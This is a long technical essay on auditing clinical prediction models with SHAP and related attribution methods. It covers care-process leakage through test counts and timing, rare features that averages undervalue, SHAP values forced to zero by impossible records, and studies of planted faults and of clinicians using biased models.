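Each term averages zero over the training patients. If those patients are also the background sample and the model has no pair terms, an input's marginal SHAP value in log-odds is the height of its curve. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and the curve is −0.27 for them and +0.03 for everyone else. The signed mean is zero and the mean absolute attribution is 0.054. Neither average shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and ranking inputs by the second would put asthma low, as often happens with rare features. The two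 points on the curve show this effect directly. For a neural network, plotting attributions against input values, as in the antibiotic example, gives a similar picture.

The simple repair is to delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it leaves the average score unchanged but gives asthma patients the same score as similar patients without asthma, which is still too low if asthma patients are in greater danger at home. If the term is redrawn, clinicians have to judge how much it should raise the risk. Retraining without the asthma input is less reliable, because the model could learn the same effect from correlated inputs such as wheezing or chronic lung disease.

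The curves also showed two possible problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating both before using the model.

Other curves reflected how staff had recorded the data. Most patients had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, because the dataset used zero for results that were missing or assumed normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded value lay between 40 and 120. The heart rate input therefore also reflects whether staff thought the rate was worth recording.

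### The order for a test can predict more than its result

The absence of a test is informative because sick patients have more tests. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those whom anaesthetists had rated as having life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients did.

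Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well such patterns predict survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006, and checked whether each patient was still alive three years after that period. For each of 272 types of laboratory test, they picked one test per patient at random and compared two sets of predictors. The first contained the result and any flag marking it as abnormal. The second contained the hour and weekday of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of that type, if there was one. All the models also included age, sex and race.

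Merely having a test on record was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types. For 211 of these it went with a higher risk of death. The other 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups. The white blood cell count shows how strongly timing can matter:

| When staff ordered the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
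| At 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| At 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last one | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last one | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the last one | High | 95.3% |

A normal blood test result at 4 am was associated with lower survival than an abnormal one at 4 pm, because doctors rarely order tests at night unless they are worried about a patient.

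The timing of a laboratory test predicted survival better than its result for 118 of 174 tests (68%). That figure excludes 36 tests for which neither helped, and the models behind it included the time since the previous test. When Agniel and colleagues used only one test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour of the test for 104. Much of the advantage of timing therefore comes from knowing how soon staff repeated a test.

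The models were deliberately simple, and one that included dozens of vital signs and diagnoses might gain less from the hour of a test. The hour also has an effect partly because early-morning tests are more common among patients staying in hospital. This should matter less in intensive care, where everyone is an inpatient, but the number of tests and the intervals between them still vary with how worried the staff are.

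### Measurement counts in recent intensive care models

Jandoubi and Akhloufi (2026), in *MultiCardioNet*, found such patterns among the leading features of a current deep-learning model. The model uses data from the first 24 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether a patient will start vasopressors or die in the next 48 hours. Its inputs are vital signs, radiology reports and 256 structured features, which include how often staff took each measurement and whether summaries of it are missing. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out patients from MIMIC-IV.

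To rank the structured features, the researchers shuffled one at a time among the patients and recorded how much the precision-recall area fell. Six of the top eight describe measurement patterns:

| Feature | Kind | Loss when shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest systolic blood pressure | Value | 0.0129 |
| Glucose variability missing | Presence | 0.0061 |
| Temperature variability missing | Presence | 0.0049 |
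| Lowest heart rate | Value | 0.0039 |
| Number of lactate measurements | Presence | 0.0038 |
| Number of glucose measurements | Presence | 0.0030 |
| Sodium variability missing | Presence | 0.0028 |
| Lactate variability missing | Presence | 0.0020 |

Variability here is the standard deviation, which needs at least two measurements, so a missing value probably means staff took the measurement once or not at all.

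The eight losses total 0.039, but shuffling all the structured features together caused a loss of 0.312. The list therefore covers only a small part of the model's reliance on these features. The rest may be spread over the other 248, or hidden because the model can use one feature in place of another. Shuffling all the counts and missing-value indicators together would show how much the model depends on them, but Jandoubi and Akhloufi don't report this.

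The outcome also depends on care. Of the 19,665 patients who counted as deteriorating, 91% started vasopressors and did not die in the prediction window, so the model mostly predicts a treatment decision. Its AUC fell to 0.78 for patients who died without starting the drugs. Whether a patient had a radiology report predicted deterioration on its own with an AUC of 0.68. Patients without a report were more likely to deteriorate (49% against 16%), so a missing entry doesn't always indicate a healthier patient.

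*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortality model that also receives measurement counts. It uses data from the first six hours in intensive care and summarises each of 317 charted items and laboratory tests by its mean, minimum, maximum, last value and number of measurements. If nobody took a measurement, the software fills in an average for the values but leaves the count at zero, so the inputs still show that the measurement is missing. The columns for the ECG's printed findings contain only zeros if there was no ECG in those hours, so they also carry information about whether staff ordered one. The model can learn from the staff's decisions through these inputs, but including them doesn't show how heavily it relies on them.

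Treatments can also rank highest. In *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients*, breathing support was the most influential predictor of death in intensive care, followed by the goals of treatment. Vasopressors and length of stay also ranked above the laboratory results. If length of stay means the whole stay, it is unknown when the model makes its prediction, which is why Ismukhamedova and colleagues excluded it.

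Some developers dedicate part of the network to the pattern of which measurements were taken. *Missingness as Signal* (2026) turns this pattern into an image and feeds it to the network alongside the measurements. It reports better mortality predictions than earlier methods on data derived from MIMIC, but that result doesn't show whether the gain would hold at another hospital.

### Separating physiology from care

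An auditor can start by sorting the inputs into values (such as the lowest blood pressure), presence (whether and how often staff measured something) and timing (the hour of a test or the interval since the last one). Treatments need their own group. For every patient and hour, the auditor should add up the attributions within each group before taking absolute values and pooling. Suppose a lactate result has an attribution of 0.08 and 20 count features have 0.01 each. Lactate ranks first among single features, but the counts together contribute 0.20. Positive and negative attributions within a group can cancel, so the ungrouped averages are worth keeping too.

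Some columns belong to two groups. Suppose the curve for blood urea nitrogen is −0.20 for the 60% of patients without a result and averages +0.30 for the other 40%. If a patient with a high result has an attribution of +0.70, 0.30 of it is the average for everyone who had the test and 0.40 is due to the patient's result. For a patient with a normal result and an attribution of +0.05, the split is 0.30 for the test and −0.25 for the result. This division is approximate, because the 0.30 is partly due to the poor results of the patients doctors chose to test. A separate yes-or-no input for having had the test would make it easier to separate the two effects. The Los Angeles network has no such input, which is why its zeros are ambiguous.

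The second step is to retrain the model without the presence and timing features and compare its accuracy with the original's. If accuracy drops only slightly, the hospital could use the simpler model. But the remaining inputs may still contain the deleted information. For example, if the software fills gaps by copying the last result, a long run of identical values reveals that staff did not repeat the test. The auditor can check for this by trying to predict the deleted counts from the remaining inputs.

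The third step is to test the model at hospitals with different ordering habits. A drop in accuracy alone does not show that those habits are the cause. For example, the AUC of MultiCardioNet without radiology reports fell from 0.87 to 0.72 on the eICU database, but eICU had only 68 structured features instead of 256, and its patients differed too. A better test is to compare models with and without the process features on the same new patients.

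Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, did this with models trained on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC. One version used values and their trends over 48 hours, and the other added the frequency and timing of measurements. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, is better when lower:

| Test patients | AUC, values and trends | AUC with measurement patterns added | Change in log loss |
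|---|---|---|---|
| 21,682 later patients, same hospital | 0.870 | 0.876 | −0.0056 |
| 43,878 patients, 204 other hospitals | 0.819 | 0.818 | +0.0011 |

The patterns improved predictions slightly in Boston but gave no clear benefit elsewhere (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.0009 to +0.0036). When every hospital counted equally, the patterns made predictions slightly worse. Trends improved predictions over the latest values alone in both settings.

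By contrast, models trained on the many hospitals in eICU benefited from measurement patterns, both in eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston, even when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients. Some ordering habits therefore seem to mean the same thing in many places, and a model trained at a single hospital may not be able to distinguish them from local routine. The separation isn't perfect, because the calculated trend also depends on when staff took the measurements.

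An auditor without records from other hospitals can still simulate a change in routine by removing measurements from the records available. Pike kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements, choosing the same number either at random or spread across the 48 hours. Spreading them out improved the log loss by 0.043 for the model that used measurement patterns but only 0.007 for the model that didn't, so the first was about six times as sensitive to when staff took the measurements. The patterns also stopped improving predictions on the reduced records until the models were retrained on similarly reduced data.

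### When reliance on care is acceptable

Relying on the care process does little harm if the prediction won't change the care it is based on. For example, a hospital can use the number of blood tests to forecast how many intensive care beds it will need next week, as long as it checks the forecasts regularly. Agniel and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers could use short intervals between tests to help identify abnormal results in insurance data that don't include the results.

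Learning from the care given is much riskier when the model helps decide who receives that care. In the pneumonia case, patients with a low predicted risk would have lost the treatment that made their risk low. Test counts can create a similar loop. If the model predicts low risk for patients with few lactate tests, and staff order fewer tests for patients with low predicted risk, the prediction may stay low while a patient gets worse.

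Whether laboratory orders are useful inputs to an early warning system depends on who receives the alarm. The doctor who ordered a blood test at 4 am learns little from an alarm triggered by that order, but an emergency team covering the whole hospital may not know that a colleague is worried. Such a model is poorly suited to comparing hospitals, because a hospital that orders many tests would appear to have sicker patients, which would make its death rate look better than it should.

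Even an acceptable use can stop working when routines change. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, gives the example of nurses who must start ticking a box for every routine check because it counts towards their performance reviews. A missing tick may then no longer carry information about the patient. Doctors may also change what they order in response to the model. A hospital that relies on such features should track how often staff order each test and, when that changes, repeat the comparison with and without these features.

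## Features that look unimportant on average but still matter

A model can depend on a feature whose mean absolute attribution is low. If the feature is rare, such as asthma in the pneumonia data, the average can dilute a large effect on a few patients. SHAP values can even be zero for every patient although the predictions depend on the feature. Most audits can miss such features because they publish only the ten or twenty with the highest mean absolute attribution, and readers tend to assume that the model hardly uses the rest.

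### Rare features

Take a linear model with a yes/no feature that a share *p* of patients have and that adds *w* to their score. With the same patients as background, the attribution is *w*(1 − *p*) for patients who have the feature and −*wp* for the others. The mean absolute attribution is therefore

$$p\cdot|w|(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot|w|\,p=|w|\cdot 2p(1-p)$$

A rare feature's average importance is roughly 2*p* times its effect, where *p* is the share of patients who have it. Halving the number of patients with a condition therefore halves its apparent importance. A feature with an effect of 2 that 1% of patients have scores 0.040, which ranks it below a feature with an effect of 0.1 that half the patients have, at 0.050. If effects are measured in log-odds, the rare feature raises a 10% risk of death to 45%, while the common one raises it to 10.9%.

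Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found features that rarely mattered but had large effects when they did. Their model predicted death over about twenty years from 79 features of 14,407 people in NHANES I, an American health survey. For each feature, they plotted every person's attribution as a dot, rather than showing only the average as a bar. Many medical tests had a long tail of dots toward higher risk, so a test with a low average could still dominate the prediction for a few people. Because these rare effects always raised the risk, Lundberg and colleagues infer that there are many ways for people with abnormal measurements to die early but few ways for them to live unusually long.

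### Other ways to rank the same attributions

Such plots become unwieldy with hundreds of features, so developers use averages instead. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools, several of them on medical data. All ten relied on rankings by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work, for example to check whether a model used sensible features. Some already knew that these rankings undervalue rare features with a large influence.

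The researchers then compared four summaries of the same SHAP values:

- the mean absolute attribution
- the range, which is the highest attribution minus the lowest
- the typical range, which is the 95th percentile minus the 5th
- the share of people for whom the feature is among the three largest attributions

In two models, some features' ranks changed considerably depending on how importance was measured. One model used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and the other used NHANES data to predict the risk of death. Age had the highest mean absolute attribution in both. In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range, because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain ranked third by the mean, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean,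 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%.

In the mortality model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. Okeson and colleagues suggest that the red cell result may be due to outliers. It could equally come from a real effect in a small group, since the typical range ignores anything that affects fewer than 5% of people in one direction. The two invented features show how much the choice of summary matters:

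| Summary | Effect of 2 in 1% of patients | Effect of 0.1 in half the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Root mean square | 0.199 | 0.050 |
| Range | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Typical range | 0 | 0.10 |
| 99.5th percentile of the absolute attribution | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| Share of patients with an absolute attribution above 0.5 | 1% | 0% |

The typical range is even worse than the mean here, because 99% of patients have the same attribution of −0.02. The full range, from the lowest to the highest attribution, recovers the effect exactly, but it depends on only two patients, so a single typing error can inflate it.

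### What developers made of four rankings

Seven of the ten developers took part in a second study. Three who regularly worked with medical data received the mortality model, and the other four received the income model. Each developer first saw the usual ranking and plots of every feature's attributions, then explained what the model had learned and how they would debug it. They then saw all four rankings and reconsidered their answers.

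Five of the seven looked for features whose rank changed between the lists and used these changes to find outliers or other problems. One started from the ranking by top-three frequency and noticed a group of people in the mortality data with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and probably meant a missing or mistyped value.

The participants also became less certain that they understood the model. One no longer knew which ranking to trust, and another said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" on each feature's importance. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this because they thought the single ranking made people overconfident. The plots in the first round already contained the same information but had not made the participants cautious.

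This is encouraging but weak evidence. Everyone saw the single ranking first, so some of the doubt may have come from being asked the same questions twice. The study also didn't score participants' answers, so we don't know whether they became better at judging the model or just more hesitant. Participants objected mainly to the time needed to compare several lists, and one said that developers under pressure might skip the extra ones. A hospital that wants the comparison made should probably require it in the audit report.

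### SHAP values of zero for every patient

If a feature's attributions are all zero, no summary of them can reveal that the feature matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that even exact SHAP values can be zero for a feature that affects the model's output. In their main example, a model has two features, and all the data points lie on a ring. The model's output clearly changes with feature 1, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero everywhere on the ring.

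This happens because the marginal average combines one data point's value of feature 1 with another's value of feature 2. Many of these combinations lie in the hole of the ring or outside it, where there are no data. The model's outputs there don't affect any real prediction, but they do affect the SHAP values, so one can choose outputs that cancel the effect of feature 1 on the ring.

To find such outputs, the researchers divided the plane into a grid with one output per cell. SHAP values are weighted sums of these outputs, so they could use linear programming, a standard optimisation method. They required the SHAP values of feature 1 to be zero in every cell of the ring and maximised the difference between the outputs of two cells that differ only in feature 1.

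A smaller invented case can arise from an ordinary clinical table. Suppose a model has one input for ventilator pressure (low, high or none) and another for whether the patient is on a ventilator. Only three of the six combinations can occur:

| Pressure | On a ventilator | Share of patients | Predicted risk | SHAP value of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 25% | 0.20 | 0 |
| High | Yes | 25% | 0.40 | 0 |
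| None | No | 50% | 0.10 | 0 |
| None | Yes | Impossible | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Low | No | Impossible | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| High | No | Impossible | 0.10 | −0.05 |

For a patient on high pressure, the software starts from the base value of 0.20, the average prediction for real patients. If it adds the pressure first, it averages over patients on and off ventilators and gets (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25, a rise of 0.05. If it adds the ventilator input first, it averages over all pressures and gets 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.45. Adding the pressure then lowers the prediction by 0.05 to 0.40, so the pressure's two changes average to zero.

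High ventilator pressure doubles a ventilated patient's predicted risk, yet all the attribution goes to the input that records whether the patient is on a ventilator, which has a mean absolute attribution of 0.10. That input is redundant because a pressure of "none" already identifies the patients without a ventilator. An auditor who trusted the ranking would therefore remove the pressure and keep the redundant input. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) discusses a related fault, citing classifiers in which exact SHAP values rank features with no influence on a prediction above those with the most.

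The examples were constructed deliberately, and an ordinary trained network is very unlikely to cancel an effect so exactly. Partial cancellation is more plausible, because training barely constrains what a network predicts for impossible patients. A dishonest supplier could also cause cancellation on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Slack and others, who exploited predictions outside the data to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

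### The extended support and the shuffling remedy

In the ventilator table, the pressure has non-zero SHAP values only in the impossible rows, which suggests checking those rows as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as every combination of values that the features take individually, whether or not those values occur together. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in it.

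With two features, the proof takes a few lines. Write *v*₁ for the average output once the model knows only feature 1, *v*₂ for the average once it knows only feature 2, and *v*₀ for the base value. The SHAP value of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v_1(x_1)-v_0\bigr]+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1,x_2)-v_2(x_2)\bigr]$$

If this is zero for every combination, then

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v_2(x_2)-v_1(x_1)+v_0$$

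Averaging both sides over feature 2 with *x*₁ held fixed turns the left side into *v*₁(*x*₁), which means 2*v*₁(*x*₁) equals a constant. So *v*₁ doesn't change with *x*₁, and the output depends only on *x*₂. The argument fails if the SHAP values are zero only for real patients, because the average over feature 2 includes impossible combinations, for which the equation may not hold.

The practical remedy changes only the data that go into the SHAP software:

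1. Shuffle every column of the patient table separately, so that each feature keeps its own values but loses its connection to the others.
2. Use the shuffled table both as the background sample and as the patients to explain.
3. Run KernelSHAP and average the absolute attributions as usual.

For the ventilator model, the mean absolute attribution of pressure rises from 0 to 0.106, so the auditor would keep it.

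Real averages are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers also prove a version for small ones. Suppose a model with *d* inputs predicts values between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute attribution on the extended data is at most ε. Then some function *g* that doesn't use the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^{*}\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon$$

where the star means an average over the extended data. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the error from a limited sample. It applies even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly, which is unusual for a guarantee about this method.

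The bound is too loose to be useful for the Los Angeles model, which has 398 inputs and therefore a *d*² of 158,404. Always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the theorem adds nothing unless ε is below about 0.0000016. In the earlier KernelSHAP example, noise gave an unused feature a mean absolute attribution of 0.016, ten thousand times that threshold. Dropping a feature may cause much less error than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The bound is more useful with ten inputs, where an ε of 0.0001 guarantees a root mean square error below 0.1.

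### Impossible patients in intensive care

Shuffling turns real records into patients who could not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. Shuffling an intensive care table would give lactate results to patients who had no lactate test. Suppose a table has 20 pairs of linked columns, and each pair still makes sense in half the shuffled rows. If the pairs are independent of one another, only about one row in a million makes sense for all 20 pairs.

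Shuffling can produce even less realistic patient records when the data are hourly. If the auditor shuffles every hour separately, a patient's heart rate might go from 60 to 180 and back to 75 within three hours. Shuffling each feature's row of the matrix as a unit keeps the course of every measurement realistic, but it can still combine one patient's failing circulation with a healthy patient's drug record.

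These records are useful for proving that a model ignores an input, since a hidden dependence may appear only there. But using them means the test will keep some features that a hospital could drop. In the ventilator example, the redundant ventilator input still has non-zero attributions after shuffling because the model responds to it in impossible records.

Shuffling is a misleading way to measure how much a feature matters to patients. Half the shuffled ventilator records are impossible, and they account for about 65% of the pressure's new average of 0.106. The bound for small averages has a similar weakness because it averages the error over shuffled records. If only 1% of those records resemble real patients, the mean squared error could be 0.001 overall but 0.1 among the realistic records, a typical error of about 0.32 in the predicted risk.

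*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues more broadly that importance measures based on freely shuffling feature values are misleading when a flexible model is trained on correlated features. It uses a simulation with ten features, two of them correlated, whose true effects are known. Neural networks for intensive care are also flexible models with correlated input features.

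Borgonovo and colleagues propose restricted shuffling instead. One of their methods converts each feature to a bell-shaped scale by rank, predicts the feature from all the others, and shuffles only the prediction errors. It then adds the shuffled errors to the predictions and converts the result back to the original units. An infant's weight would thus change to another weight plausible for an infant.

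They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the features are jointly normal once each is transformed to follow a bell curve. Yes/no treatments and columns full of zeros don't fit this assumption well. The method also measures only what a feature adds to the others, so, like ROAR, it gives misleading results for duplicate columns. Two copies of the same lactate result would each get an importance of zero, even if the model depends heavily on lactate.

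### Dropping a feature and measuring its effect

The shuffling theorem helps with the question of whether someone can remove a feature safely. An auditor more often wants to know how much the feature affects the patients the model will assess. The answers can differ, as they do for the ventilator pressure:

| Measure of the pressure's importance | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, real patients | 0 |
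| Mean absolute SHAP value after shuffling every column | 0.106 |
| Mean absolute change in risk when only ventilated patients swap pressures at random | 0.05 |

The last figure best describes the effect on patients, because every record it uses is possible. Half the ventilated patients receive the other pressure, which changes their risk by 0.20. The average change is 0.10 among ventilated patients and 0.05 across the unit. Swapping within a group works well when one or two columns determine which values are possible. With many linked columns, the auditor needs something like the method of Borgonovo and colleagues. Conditional SHAP values also avoid impossible records, and they give the pressure a mean absolute attribution of 0.075. However, they can attribute importance to inputs that the model never uses.

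Developers can decide whether to remove a feature by retraining the model without it and comparing the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods than SHAP exist for selecting features, and that they aimed to examine a common practice. They also found that scientists mostly use the averages to choose features for closer study and are careful about discarding the rest. One of their examples is a study of physiological age that used the averages to pick 20 of 48 variables.

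SAGE, another method based on Shapley values, divides the model's predictive performance, rather than its predictions, among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against treating any global Shapley score, including SAGE's, as a rule for selecting features. It cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who showed that the properties behind Shapley values don't guarantee a good selection.

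Retraining a model without a rare feature can also understate that feature's importance. Removing a feature present in 1% of patients may leave the overall AUC almost unchanged, even if the predicted risk for those patients falls from 45% to about 10%. The comparison should therefore include the model's accuracy among patients who have the feature.

### What to report beside the mean

Four additions to the usual ranking would catch most rare effects: the standard deviation of the attributions, one or two upper percentiles of their absolute size, the share of patients above a stated threshold, and the same figures for each patient group. Suppose the rare feature from the first example is an antifungal drug that staff give mainly to transplant patients, who make up 3% of the unit. With the whole unit as background, the report would look like this:

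| | Whole unit | Transplant patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share receiving the drug | 1% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.040 | 0.61 | 0.022 |
| Share of patients with an absolute attribution above 0.5 | 1% | 30% | 0.1% |

The unit-wide mean would put the drug near the bottom of a long list, but the group figures show that it may decide the prediction for nearly a third of transplant patients. As in the antibiotic example, the difference between the groups comes only from differences in prescribing. For yes/no features, the auditor should therefore also report the mean attribution among patients who have the feature (1.98 here) and the number of such patients.

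An audit that uses percentiles needs one high enough to reach the rarest group of interest. The 95th percentile of the drug's absolute attribution, for example, is only 0.02. No summary helps if the test data contain too few such patients. In a test set of 2,008 encounters, like the one in Los Angeles, a condition that affects one encounter in 1,000 appears about twice on average and has a 13% chance of not appearing at all. The auditor would have to collect such cases deliberately.

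The threshold should reflect a change that matters to doctors, such as one large enough to trigger an alarm, and the auditor should choose it before seeing the results. For hourly attributions, the auditor can count patients whose attributions exceed the threshold in at least one hour, so that a long stay doesn't hide a short crisis. But longer stays offer more chances to exceed it by chance. If an unused feature's estimated attributions vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 71% of 100-hour stays will contain at least one above 0.05 in absolute value. Requiring several consecutive hours above the threshold would prevent most of these false positives.

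Some researchers outside medicine already report several summaries for each feature. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score AI systems' answers, reports the mean absolute SHAP value, two measures of how SHAP values change with the feature's value, and the harmonic mean of the feature's rank. The harmonic mean gives more weight to the cases where a feature ranks near the top. If a feature ranks first for 10% of patients and 100th for the others, its ordinary average rank is about 90, but its harmonic mean rank is about 9.

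Statistical tests of the ranking don't replace these figures. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) presents a test of whether the top features would keep their places if the calculation were repeated, and sampling methods that find the top features with a chosen probability. These help an auditor avoid reading too much into a narrow lead. But they test the order under the auditor's chosen importance score, so a ranking by mean absolute attribution can pass with the antifungal drug still near the bottom.

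## Whether such audits justify trust before and after deployment

Before a hospital relies on an audit, it needs to know whether the audit would expose a serious fault that nobody suspected. Researchers can test this by building a fault into a model and checking whether explanations reveal it.

### Planted faults

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge bone development from children's hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds from photographs. They planted one of three misleading signals in the training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

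To confirm that a network relied on a signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the class linked with the signal, and sound if fewer than 10% moved for any of the signals. They then compared attribution maps from four methods using a similarity score. A score of 0.2 to 0.4 means a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one and above 0.75 a strong one. The ranges for the hand X-rays cover all four methods:

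| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map and a perfect map of the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound networks, images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Faulty and sound networks, images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The methods marked the tag when it was in the image, but they largely missed the blur. They also produced false alarms, since the sound network's maps moderately resembled a perfect map of the tag (0.46 to 0.61) even though that network ignored the tag. One explanation, proposed in *Feature salience* (2026), is that attributions depend on how much a feature stands out rather than on how informative it is. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and run the model again, but not proof that the model uses it.

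The last row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the signal and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions give no reliable warning in that case. The scores alone are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, so the two networks' maps did differ. But an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the model for comparison, and one who did would still need to know how much the maps of two sound networks differ.

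The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants who had not been warned about misleading signals gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. After a warning, the median was still 3 with attribution maps and fell to 2 only with a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as the tag.

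Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to time series. Pooled clinical attributions have one clear advantage over image maps, which is that every input in a patient table has a name and a rank, even if nobody suspects it. With image maps, someone has to open an image that contains the tag to find it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of hospital mortality whose developers used numerous variables from an earlier version of MIMIC without selecting them first. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. But a model's reliance on measurement patterns can be spread over hundreds of low-ranking inputs and stay hidden in a patient table, much like the blur in images.

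### Newer tests

Later studies disagree about how much attributions can reveal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, contrary to Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report that conventional attributions failed to expose shortcuts based on small image patches. They found these shortcuts by tracing predictions back to regions of particular training images.

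*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests the mean absolute attribution. It planted a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and trained a separate classifier at each level. With the paper's own method, the mean absolute attributions of visual concepts tracked the models' reliance on the block, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. None of three variants of an older method did so reliably on both. This is good evidence that an average can follow a known fault across eleven models, but an auditor usually has only one model and no scale for judging whether its average is too high.

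Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, pooled attributions to test whether networks that read chest X-rays and brain scans rely on signs of the patient's sex. They divided each image into regions, ranked the regions by mean attribution and took each region's median rank over all test images. They did this for the network under audit, for one trained on data balanced by sex, and for one trained to predict sex. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's does, the audited network probably uses sex-related features.

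The measures were stable when the researchers retrained the networks, and they varied with how strongly sex and diagnosis were linked in the training data. The method can pick up signs that no doctor can see, but the auditor has to already suspect that sex influences the model and has to train two extra networks.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) looks for individual predictions that rest on a shortcut. For each patient, the method measures how much the prediction depends on the image, the text and the two together, then flags patients whose profile is unusual in a reference population. At one setting, it found 81% of planted text shortcuts, with a false-positive rate of 6.7% on chest X-ray data. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 predictions relied on such a shortcut, the method would flag about 8 of them correctly and 66 others falsely. A shortcut that affected most predictions would be harder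 to find, because the resulting profiles would not be unusual.

### Clinicians and a biased model

If an audit misses a fault, doctors might still notice it in the explanation for a particular patient. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

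Each participant first assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions behind the predictions. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time, and the predictions changed this as follows:

| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
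|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted low bone density and other areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians in the study still followed its advice.

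The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left participants about four points less accurate than with no AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a similar result for an ordinary model. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's predictions. Adding attribution maps raised this only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

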